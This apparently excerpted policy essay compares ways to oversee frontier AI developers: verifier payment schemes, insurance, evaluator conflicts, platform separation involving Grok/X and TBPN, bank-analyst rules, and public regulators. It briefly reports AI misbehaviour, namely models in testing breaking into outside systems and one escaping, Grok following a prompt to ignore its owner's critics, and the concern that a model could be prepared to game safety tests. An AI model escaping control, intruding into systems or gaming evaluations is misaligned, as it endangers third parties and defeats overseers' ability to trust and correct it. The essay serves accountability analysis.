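AI Frontiers objects that under most of these schemes the developer would choose and pay its verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, confirms that the FRONTIER Act lets each company hire a licensed IVO "of its choice". SB 813 lets an IVO accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses.

Suppose one verifier tells a developer to delay a release for six weeks of further tests, while another verifier is known for approving similar models in three days. The developer can hire the faster one next year. Both laws forbid fees that depend on the findings, but that rule covers only the current contract, and a verifier also cares about the next one. Other verifiers would notice which firm lost the client.

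Supporters of IVOs can point to the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules, which require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable precautions. The IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing even if they might lose a client, because losing the licence would mean losing every client. But officials may not discover a lenient verifier until something goes wrong, and they may hesitate to revoke its licence if only two or three firms can do the work.

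A simple reform would be to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. A public body could keep a list of qualified firms and pick one for each developer by lot, or rotate the firms every few years. The developer could object to a firm with a real conflict of interest, such as one that had worked for a rival, but could not search for a friendly one. Assignment would probably make it harder to match each company with a firm that has the right specialised expertise, and the public body would itself need protection from political and industry pressure.

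Under a pooled-fee system, each developer would pay into a common fund according to its size, and the fund would pay verifiers at a fixed rate. The industry would still fund the verifiers, but no single client could withhold their pay. An experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random assignment with payment from a central pool. In the United States, public companies already pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and said that by the end of 2026 the field should make progress on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 813 requires such an alternative.

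### Putting an insurer's money at risk

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. A verifier that approves a dangerous model risks its licence and reputation, but an insurer would have to pay for the damage. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and a new safeguard would cut the chance of a full payout from 2% to 1% a year. The safeguard would save the insurer an average of $10 million a year, so the insurer could afford a thorough audit and could charge a developer a higher premium for refusing the safeguard.

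Insurers may have a stronger reason to invest in safety than the companies they cover. The Institute for Law and AI compares them to a fire insurer with policies on most of a neighbourhood. One homeowner gains little from protecting the house next door, but the insurer saves money whenever a fire is kept from spreading. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would benefit from safety research that all of them could use, whereas any one developer might prefer to let a rival pay for it.

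A practical problem with compulsory insurance is that many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack the data they need to set prices, including how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, and recommends a national incident database. If a law required insurance before insurers were willing to sell it, it could stop companies from releasing models at all, which few of its supporters seem to want.

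An insurer's incentive to prevent accidents also ends at the policy limit. In the example above, it loses the same $1 billion whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so it has no extra financial reason to guard against the larger one. CSIS proposes a government backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. A backstop might persuade insurers to enter the market, but it would leave taxpayers with the extreme risks that worry people most. Developers' own liability also gives them too little financial reason to guard against the largest accidents.

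Insurance would not remove the need for evaluators either. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risk without trusted outside assessments, and CSIS recommends licensing IVOs alongside its insurance measures. Insurance and outside evaluation work better together, because a developer may want a quick approval, whereas an insurer that chose and paid the evaluator would want an accurate assessment of the risk, at least for accidents small enough for it to cover.

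### The evaluators' own interests

Even with better payment rules, outside evaluations would have to draw on experts who have interests of their own. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for them.

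OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that its contract had kept it from revealing the funding sooner. It admitted that it should have insisted on more transparency. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April, the model scored about 10%. Differences in the model version and computing power could explain the gap, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had no good way to rule out cheating. FrontierMath measures mathematical skill. The same arrangement would be more worrying in a test for dangerous abilities, where a developer that knew the questions could prepare its model to look safe. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to see or train on an evaluator's private tests without consent.

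The people who argue for outside audits may gain from them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists its authors' employers on the first page. They include METR and Apollo Research, which could carry out such audits, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in insurance for AI. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, also contributed. Freedman and Hadfield promote the licensing model that Freedman's organisation drafted. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but readers should treat them as advocates with relevant experience.

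Government advisers and the people who oversee AI companies come from the same small group. Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the California report, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust seven months after the report appeared. Because the appointment came later, its timing gives no reason to doubt the report.

The United Nations faces the same difficulty with its scientific panel on AI, whose members' outside ties attracted attention in September 2026. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel summarises research for governments and does not approve models, so a member's tie to a company matters less than it would for the lead auditor of that company's next release.

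## The case for separating the platform and the message from the developer

If an outside evaluator finds that a model is dangerous, a developer that also owns a platform where people discuss AI can influence how many people see the finding. Supporters of structural separation think audits and committees are too weak a check on someone who owns the model, the product built on it and the platform. A supervisor would have to watch thousands of small choices about wording and ranking, most of which leave no public record. With separation, the people making those choices would no longer gain from them.

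Lawmakers could force the owner to sell one of the businesses. They could also let a company keep both, but require the people who run them to report to different managers and limit their contact with each other.

### Grok, X and Elon Musk

Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022 and founded xAI in 2023. xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to users on X, where researchers and executives also argue about AI. Musk can affect whose posts get seen there. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the reach of his posts after one about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's.

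In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot) told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI and changed the prompt without asking. xAI removed the instruction.

In May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posted about. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning. It did not name the person, but it promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes to them and monitor replies around the clock.

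Grok's worst episode of 2025 damaged Musk's interests. On 8 July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, days after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had made Grok echo extremist posts for 16 hours. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please users. That week, users noticed that a new version often searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, and xAI told the model to stop. In November Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on users manipulating it.

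Each of these explanations could be true, but no outsider could check them against xAI's records. Musk has also changed Grok's answers openly. In July 2025 a user complained that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix the answer, and a day later Grok named low birth rates, one of his long-standing worries. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions and found that by July xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but about a third to the left. Musk could therefore change Grok's answers, though imprecisely, and he could do the same when users ask whether xAI tests its models properly.

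### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of other people, and many asked it to undress women and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

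Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images, and French police searched X's Paris office. Ofcom said it could not investigate the making of images in the separate Grok app because of how Britain's Online Safety Act treats chatbots, so it could act against X as a platform but only partly against Grok as a model.

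Meanwhile, Musk's companies were becoming more closely tied to one another and to the US government. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would run on Pentagon networks. On 2 February, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI, which had bought X in March 2025. An American regulator that wants to punish X must now act against a company that launches the government's satellites.

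A separately owned X would have been xAI's customer and could have switched off Grok's image tools to protect its own reputation. It might also have kept them on because they brought in traffic. "Nudifying" tools had spread on other platforms that did not share an owner with the tools' developers. Common ownership probably made a slow response more likely, but it was not the only cause.

### The railway precedent

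American railways once posed a similar problem. Several owned coal mines and also carried the coal of competing mines, so they could ruin a competitor by charging it more or sending it too few wagons. In 1906 Congress passed the commodities clause, which barred railways from carrying across state lines most goods they had produced or owned, with an exception for timber.

In 1909 the Supreme Court held that the clause still let a railway carry coal from a mining company in which it merely owned shares. Railways moved their mines into affiliated companies, and the courts spent years deciding which of these were truly separate.

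The legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, drew on this history in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) to argue that a dominant digital platform should not compete with the businesses that depend on it. A shopping site that sells its own batteries, for instance, can rank them above a rival's, and regulators may struggle to prove that it did so unfairly. Khan thought a ban on owning both the platform and a business that sells on it would be easier to enforce than a rule against favouritism, because officials can see who owns a company more easily than they can inspect a ranking formula.

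Something like this happened on X in June 2025. Less than three months after xAI bought it, X barred outside developers from using its posts to train large AI models, while xAI kept its own access. Musk's companies made much the same complaint about others in August 2025, when X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that Apple favoured ChatGPT over Grok on the iPhone.

But Khan was writing about platforms that other businesses can't avoid, and OpenAI and Anthropic reach most of their customers without X. The case for making Musk sell X therefore rests more on its role in public debate than on competition.

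A rule would also have to cover separate companies under common control. A ban on one company owning both the AI developer and the platform would miss them, leaving the same gap as the commodities clause. Musk controlled both xAI and X, but they were still separate companies in February 2025, when Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore criticism of him.

### A talk show inside OpenAI

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI acquired a much smaller channel, TBPN, a daily live technology show hosted by John Coogan and Jordi Hays. The Next Web (2026) put its audience at around 70,000 viewers an episode, and Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) gave a reported price in the "low hundreds of millions". The show's value lies in who watches it and in its guests, who have included Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

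Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said in *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (2026) that TBPN would choose its own guests, run its own programming and make its own editorial decisions, and that the agreement protected this independence. Altman said he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

The rest of the arrangement makes that independence harder to keep. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and Simo wrote that its team would also help OpenAI with communications and marketing. The same people might therefore work on a product's launch campaign and interview one of its critics.

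TBPN also gave up its independent income. It was on track to earn $30 million from advertising in 2026 but would close that business under OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*. Its sponsors had included Google's Gemini division, which competes with OpenAI. Without advertisers, the show no longer has to please OpenAI's rivals, but it depends on OpenAI for money.

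Lehane told Semafor that the show would be more effective the more people recognised it as independent. This is a reasonable defence. OpenAI has a reason not to interfere with the hosts, since viewers may leave if the show becomes an advertisement. But that reason is weakest when a story could seriously hurt the company, because suppressing one damaging interview might be worth more to OpenAI than keeping a few thousand viewers.

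### Promises of editorial independence

Newspaper owners have made promises like OpenAI's. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, for about $5 billion in 2007, the sellers demanded protection for the paper's journalism. The parties set up a committee of five outsiders, and the owner needed its approval to appoint or remove the top editors.

The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned in April 2008, four months after the sale closed. The committee learned of his resignation only after he and the company had agreed on it, and complained that News Corporation should have consulted it earlier. It then approved Murdoch's choice of successor. The committee's veto over dismissals did little to protect an editor whom the owner could persuade to leave. Murdoch had given similar undertakings when he bought The Times of London in 1981, and its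 editor, Harold Evans, left under pressure a year later.

Yet the Journal's reporters kept real freedom. In 2015 they exposed Theranos, a blood-testing company in which Murdoch had invested about $125 million. According to John Carreyrou, who wrote the story, Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, asked Murdoch to stop it, and he refused. Besides the committee, the paper had a large newsroom and a reputation to protect, so it is hard to say how much the written promise contributed.

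TBPN has weaker protection than the Journal had. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Lehane's account of the agreement mentions an outside committee, and a company of 11 people has a small newsroom. OpenAI could strengthen the promise by publishing the clause and letting an outsider enforce it. It could also end the hosts' marketing work, following the approach US regulators took with banks.

### How Wall Street separated analysts from bankers

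In the late 1990s investment banks earned large fees by selling companies' shares to the public, and they also employed analysts who told investors which shares to buy. A bank could lose a company's business if its analyst criticised the company, so bankers pressed analysts for favourable reports. Investigators found emails in which Henry Blodget, a star analyst at Merrill Lynch, privately disparaged internet shares that his team was recommending.

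In April 2003 ten banks agreed to pay roughly $1.4 billion and change how they worked, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Two more banks settled in 2004. Regulators let the banks keep their research departments but regulated almost every point of contact between analysts and bankers.

The SEC's *Addendum A*, which set out the new rules, barred the head of research from reporting to anyone with direct responsibility for investment banking. Bankers had no say in analysts' budgets, evaluations or pay. They could ask an analyst about a proposed deal only through research managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer present. An analyst who advised the committee that decided whether to take on a deal had to have a chance to speak without the bankers in the room.

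The banks' analysts became less biased after the settlement. *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that analysts' bias towards companies with ties to their own bank fell substantially at the banks that had settled but persisted at other banks. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative after the settlement and related rules. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) compared the United States with other countries, and its results were less clear. Optimism about clients fell more in the United States when measured over the 180 days around a merger announcement, but the evidence for the 90 days before one was mixed.

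The contrast between the banks that settled and those that did not is the most useful evidence for AI, because it suggests that the settlement reduced bias more than general industry rules did. But the banks that settled also paid heavy fines and were publicly disgraced, so fear of another case may have reduced their bias as much as the separation did.

It is also unclear how much harm the analysts' bias had done. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, found that share prices responded as if investors already discounted the advice of analysts with conflicts. Professional traders can do that because they know the direction of a bank analyst's bias. The public can't easily do the same with an AI executive, who may have reasons both to play a risk down and to play it up.

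In December 2025 the SEC agreed to drop the settlement's remaining rules, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a court approved the change. Many of the restrictions survive in FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a 2015 rule that covers the whole industry. FINRA is the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the SEC supervises.

The main loss was the rule that someone must supervise every business conversation between analysts and bankers. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the change in The Wall Street Journal. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, replied in *Time to Move On* that analysts at several of the settling banks had improperly sought work on a share sale in 2014, while the settlement was still in force. He is right that supervision did not stop them, though nobody knows how many other attempts it prevented.

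### Applying the analyst rules to an AI company

Safety evaluators at an AI company are in much the same position as bank analysts, since both judge products that their employer wants to sell. Applying the bank rules to AI companies would change whom the evaluators report to, how the company pays them and who can edit what they write.

Bank analysts could ultimately answer to the chief executive if he had no direct responsibility for investment banking. But an AI company's chief executive is usually closely involved in the main product, so under the same rule the head of safety testing would have to report to someone else, such as the board (as Caputo proposed) or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

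The rules on bank analysts' pay would need to be stricter for AI evaluators. Analysts' pay could not depend on investment banking revenue, but it could depend on the results of the whole firm, which was tolerable because a large bank has many other businesses. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the models are nearly the whole business. An evaluator with $1 million of company shares gains $50,000 if a release lifts the price by 5%, even if her bonus doesn't depend on the launch. This is a further reason to pay evaluators in cash or diversified funds.

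Banks also had to base a significant part of a lead analyst's pay on the quality and accuracy of their work. An AI company could ask an evaluator to estimate, before a model is released, the chance that outsiders will get past its safeguards within 90 days, and then score her estimates over many models. This would reward accuracy rather than optimism or alarm. Scoring would not work for catastrophes, which are too rare.

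The system card corresponds to the analyst's report. FINRA bars bankers from reviewing an analyst's report before publication and lets the company covered by the report check only the facts. Lawyers and compliance staff may still review it. A similar rule for AI would let a product manager point out that a test used the wrong version of a model, but not ask for a gentler description of the result. Communications staff could write the launch announcement but not the safety findings. OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT-5 would have broken such a rule, because OpenAI's communications staff had to approve the text.

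Several other bank rules have fairly direct equivalents.

| Rule for banks | Equivalent at an AI company | Status for banks |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts and bankers discuss deals only through research managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer present | Product managers discuss unfinished test results with evaluators only in recorded, supervised meetings | Ended with the settlement's rules; banks may still choose to do it |
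| A bank that stops covering a company publishes a final report, and the settlement required it to explain why | A developer that drops a safety test publishes a last result and its reasons | FINRA still requires a final report, or an explanation if a report is impracticable |
| Staff may not retaliate against an analyst for an unfavourable report | Managers may not punish an evaluator whose finding delays a release | In force |
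| Each bank pays for research from at least three outside firms, which an independent consultant obtains | Each developer pays for outside evaluations that someone else commissions | Required for five years only |

The requirement to buy outside research also addresses the worry about evaluators chosen and paid by the developer. The banks paid $432.5 million for the research but did not control which reports their customers received. The money and a consultant who did not answer to the bankers made it possible to give investors a second opinion without breaking up the banks.

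The gains may not reach everyone equally. A later study found that the reforms improved analysts' best recommendations for institutional investors but helped retail investors less, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*. Similarly, a more candid system card might help security firms and journalists more than ordinary users, few of whom will read it.

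### What separation could cost

Evaluators need close contact with the people who build a model. They may have to ask how the developer trained it or whether an odd result comes from a broken test, and engineers need the evaluators' findings to fix faults. Strict separation could make models less safe if it turned a ten-minute conversation into a week of paperwork.

Banks had a mild form of this problem after the settlement, which required them to set up committees to review analysts' rating changes and large changes in price forecasts before publication. Piorkowski (2024) found that this created friction for analysts. An AI company can reduce this friction by letting evaluators and engineers talk freely about how a model works, while keeping managers with a stake in the launch date out of the decision on whether the model has passed its safety tests. Fast-moving security incidents would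 also need an exception, with a record for the overseers to read afterwards.

Separating X from xAI would sacrifice some benefits of combining them. Grok can use live posts to answer questions about current events, and the same managers can fix a fault in the chatbot and remove the harmful posts it produced. Contracts between separate companies could preserve much of this, as they do when a phone maker installs another firm's search engine. These arrangements would be slower to change, which matters in an emergency, but each company would have its own reason to object to the other's mistakes.

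A US law forcing Musk to sell X would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a social network's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. Musk could argue that the government was punishing him for his views, and that argument would be much stronger if the law named him or singled out X.

The Court has nevertheless upheld some limits on who may own media. In 1978 it allowed a ban on common ownership of a newspaper and a broadcaster in the same area, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce, a constraint that does not apply to websites. In January 2025 it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, relying on national-security concerns about users' data. Neither ruling clearly covers an American who owns both a chatbot and a social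 network.

Rules that apply inside the developer would probably be easier to defend, especially if they governed evaluators' pay and whom they report to. A ban on executives editing a system card is closer to a restriction on speech, and companies could also object to laws that compel them to publish one. Lawmakers could make the ban less restrictive by letting executives publish their own response beside the evaluators' findings, so that readers would know who wrote each.

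## The case for a public regulator

A company's test results would be more reliable if its executives did not control the evaluators, but someone must still decide whether the risk those results reveal is acceptable. Supporters of a public regulator think no company can properly make that decision, because much of the risk falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

Suppose honest tests find that a new model has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Shareholders may accept that risk for the profit, and customers for a better product. A nurse in Lisbon who has never used the model also bears part of the risk, but she can't refuse it by selling shares or cancelling a subscription. Evaluators can estimate the risk, but their expertise gives them no authority to accept it on her behalf. Democracies usually leave decisions like this to officials who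 answer to an elected government, and give them the power to inspect an activity and stop it.

A regulator with access to the model could also check whether a company is exaggerating its dangers. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said industry warnings about human extinction could be part of the marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That rule is too simple, because a company can sell a dangerous model to a few vetted customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. But a company would have less reason to advertise danger if a regulator might act on its warnings.

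### From notice to penalty

A regulator with full powers would be involved well before a model's launch. Developers would have to notify it when a model in training passed a set level of computing power or ability, and report serious incidents within days. Inspectors would then have a legal right to examine the model with and without its safeguards, read the test logs and speak to the staff who ran the tests. They could repeat the company's tests and add their own. They would not have to sign the company's contract or let its communications team approve their report.

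The regulator would then decide whether the model could be released. It could copy the FDA's rule for starting a drug trial, under which a company may begin 30 days after filing its plans unless the agency puts the trial on hold. This would keep a slow regulator from blocking a product by doing nothing, although an overworked one might fail to stop a dangerous model in time. If a company hid a test result or released a model during a hold, the regulator could fine it and order the model off the market.

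The European Commission comes closest to having these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and restrict their availability in serious cases. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models, but only with the developers' agreement.

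| Step | European Commission | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developers must notify it of the most powerful models and report serious incidents | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Access | Can demand documents and access to a model | By agreement | By agreement |
| Testing | Can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | Tests some models before release | Tests some models, mainly for national-security risks |
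| Permission | Developers need none, but it can later restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No power to stop a release | No power to stop a release |
| Penalty | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd description for an independent evaluator. In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that let it test their models. Its approach has some merit, because engineers may speak more freely to officials who can't punish them. But neither CAISI nor the British institute could stop a company from releasing a model despite a bad result.

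### Europe's first months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. It asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright, and separately asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office headed them "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, this type of request carries no duty to reply. Mondaq, however, describes requests to developers of general-purpose models as legally binding, with fines for ignoring them. A developer with €50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

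The office soon faced a harder case in the hacking incidents of summer 2026. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting.

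On 6 November the office sent the two companies further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that they had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that she still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission also asked how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

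This sequence supports the case for binding powers, because the companies' voluntary answers did not satisfy the officials who read them. It also shows how much a regulator depends on the companies it supervises, since no law can make a developer report an incident it has not noticed.

The law may have a larger gap, because both companies' models were still in testing when they broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Even if the courts accept this reading, the Commission could act only after a model escaped, so it could not have ordered OpenAI to secure the test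 beforehand.

By late November the Commission was still gathering information. An open letter from civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to back the next steps, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that the signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, since the law's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

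### The Atomic Energy Commission

Governments have had much the same conflict of interest as AI companies. In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to develop civilian nuclear power and to license the plants. The officials who judged whether a reactor was safe therefore worked for an agency whose success depended on more reactors being built.

The conflict affected what the AEC told the public. In 1965, scientists working for the agency estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the estimate until 1973, when opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue. In hearings that began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards for emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting.

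Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development. Most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC and kept their old habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC's work and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

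No American power reactor has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island, but the better training and equipment that followed it may explain this better than the split does. Critics later made the opposite complaint, that the NRC had become too cautious. It approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although rising costs and weak demand for electricity also put off buyers. An agency that gets all the blame for an accident but no credit for a useful plant is biased toward caution.

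### Japan after Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After a tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, a parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made. It found that both the safety agency and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant. Two electricity companies disclosed that the agency had asked them to bring people to public meetings to speak in favour of nuclear projects.

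In September 2012 Japan replaced its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. New rules restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so inspectors had less reason to please those ministries.

Japan's new nuclear regulator has refused powerful applicants. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures, and it did not lift the ban until the end of 2023. In November 2024 it rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because an active fault might lie beneath it, its first outright refusal under the post-Fukushima standards. Such decisions are better evidence that a regulator is working than an absence of serious accidents, which are rare anyway.

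Stricter oversight has been expensive. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima disaster, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024, partly because of court rulings and local opposition. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices after the shutdown led people to heat their homes less, and that this caused more deaths than the accident. Similarly, a regulator that delays a useful AI model could harm people without their knowing it.

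### The offshore-drilling agency

The US Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them and inspected their rigs. It had a financial interest in drilling as well as a promotional one, because more drilling brought in more money for the government.

Some inspectors at the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had grown close to the companies they inspected. In May 2010, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff in a Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from these companies. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and found no violations.

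The report covered events before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. A presidential commission concluded that the agency had long put revenue ahead of safety and lacked the expertise to supervise deepwater drilling. By October 2011 the Interior Department had split it into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

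The results were disappointing at first. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. All three bodies still answered to the same cabinet secretary, who also wanted to expand or restrict drilling, depending on the president's policy.

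Of the three splits, Japan's seems to have changed the regulator's behaviour most. It moved the regulator out of the ministry that promoted the industry and limited its staff's ability to return there. But it also followed the worst disaster, so public anger may explain some of the change.

### Expertise and capture

The most common objection to a public regulator is that officials would not understand the models. Only 40 of the 140 staff at the EU's AI Office worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe. Governments also struggle to hire more experts, because nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. A regulator that can't judge a test for biological weapons may accept whatever the company's scientists tell it, or block a safe model.

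A regulator can test a model without being able to build one, and the British institute has shown that a government can recruit people who do this well. With its own laboratory and computers, a regulator could run the most important tests itself and leave routine ones to licensed private verifiers. The European Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts who serve renewable two-year terms and publish declarations of interest. Its members include Miles Brundage and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, so Europe draws on the same small pool of experts as everyone else. However, the panel only advises, which limits the damage a member's outside interests could do.

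Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often end up controlling their regulators, because each company cares far more about the rules than each member of the public does. Companies can gain this control without bribes, because officials meet their staff every week and rely on them for information, and some officials hope to work for the companies later.

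Long cooling-off periods would help keep the hope of a future industry job from influencing the regulator's staff. Funding is an easier problem, because the industry can pay compulsory fees, as under the pooled-fee system for verifiers. The NRC gets most of its budget this way. Legislators should set the amount and terms. US drug companies, whose fees fund much of the FDA's drug review, renegotiate the programme with the agency every five years, including its deadlines for decisions, which gives them some influence over how it works.

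### Political control

A public regulator answers to politicians, who may want something other than safety. A president could tell it to approve a supporter's model or delay a critic's. Advocates of regulation therefore usually propose giving its leaders fixed terms and protection from removal, as the Federal Reserve's governors have.

Fixed terms protect regulators' independence less than they seem to. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, four years before his term ended. In Japan, some politicians and electricity companies thought the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki was too strict about earthquake risks. He left the nuclear authority when his first term ended in 2014, and the government appointed a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry. A single long term would remove the hope of reappointment, but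 only courts willing to enforce the term can protect a commissioner from dismissal.

The state also has its own interests in AI, including as a customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the company went to court. Whatever the merits of those bans, a government that punishes a developer for limiting how its model is used is badly placed to judge whether the developer is careful enough.

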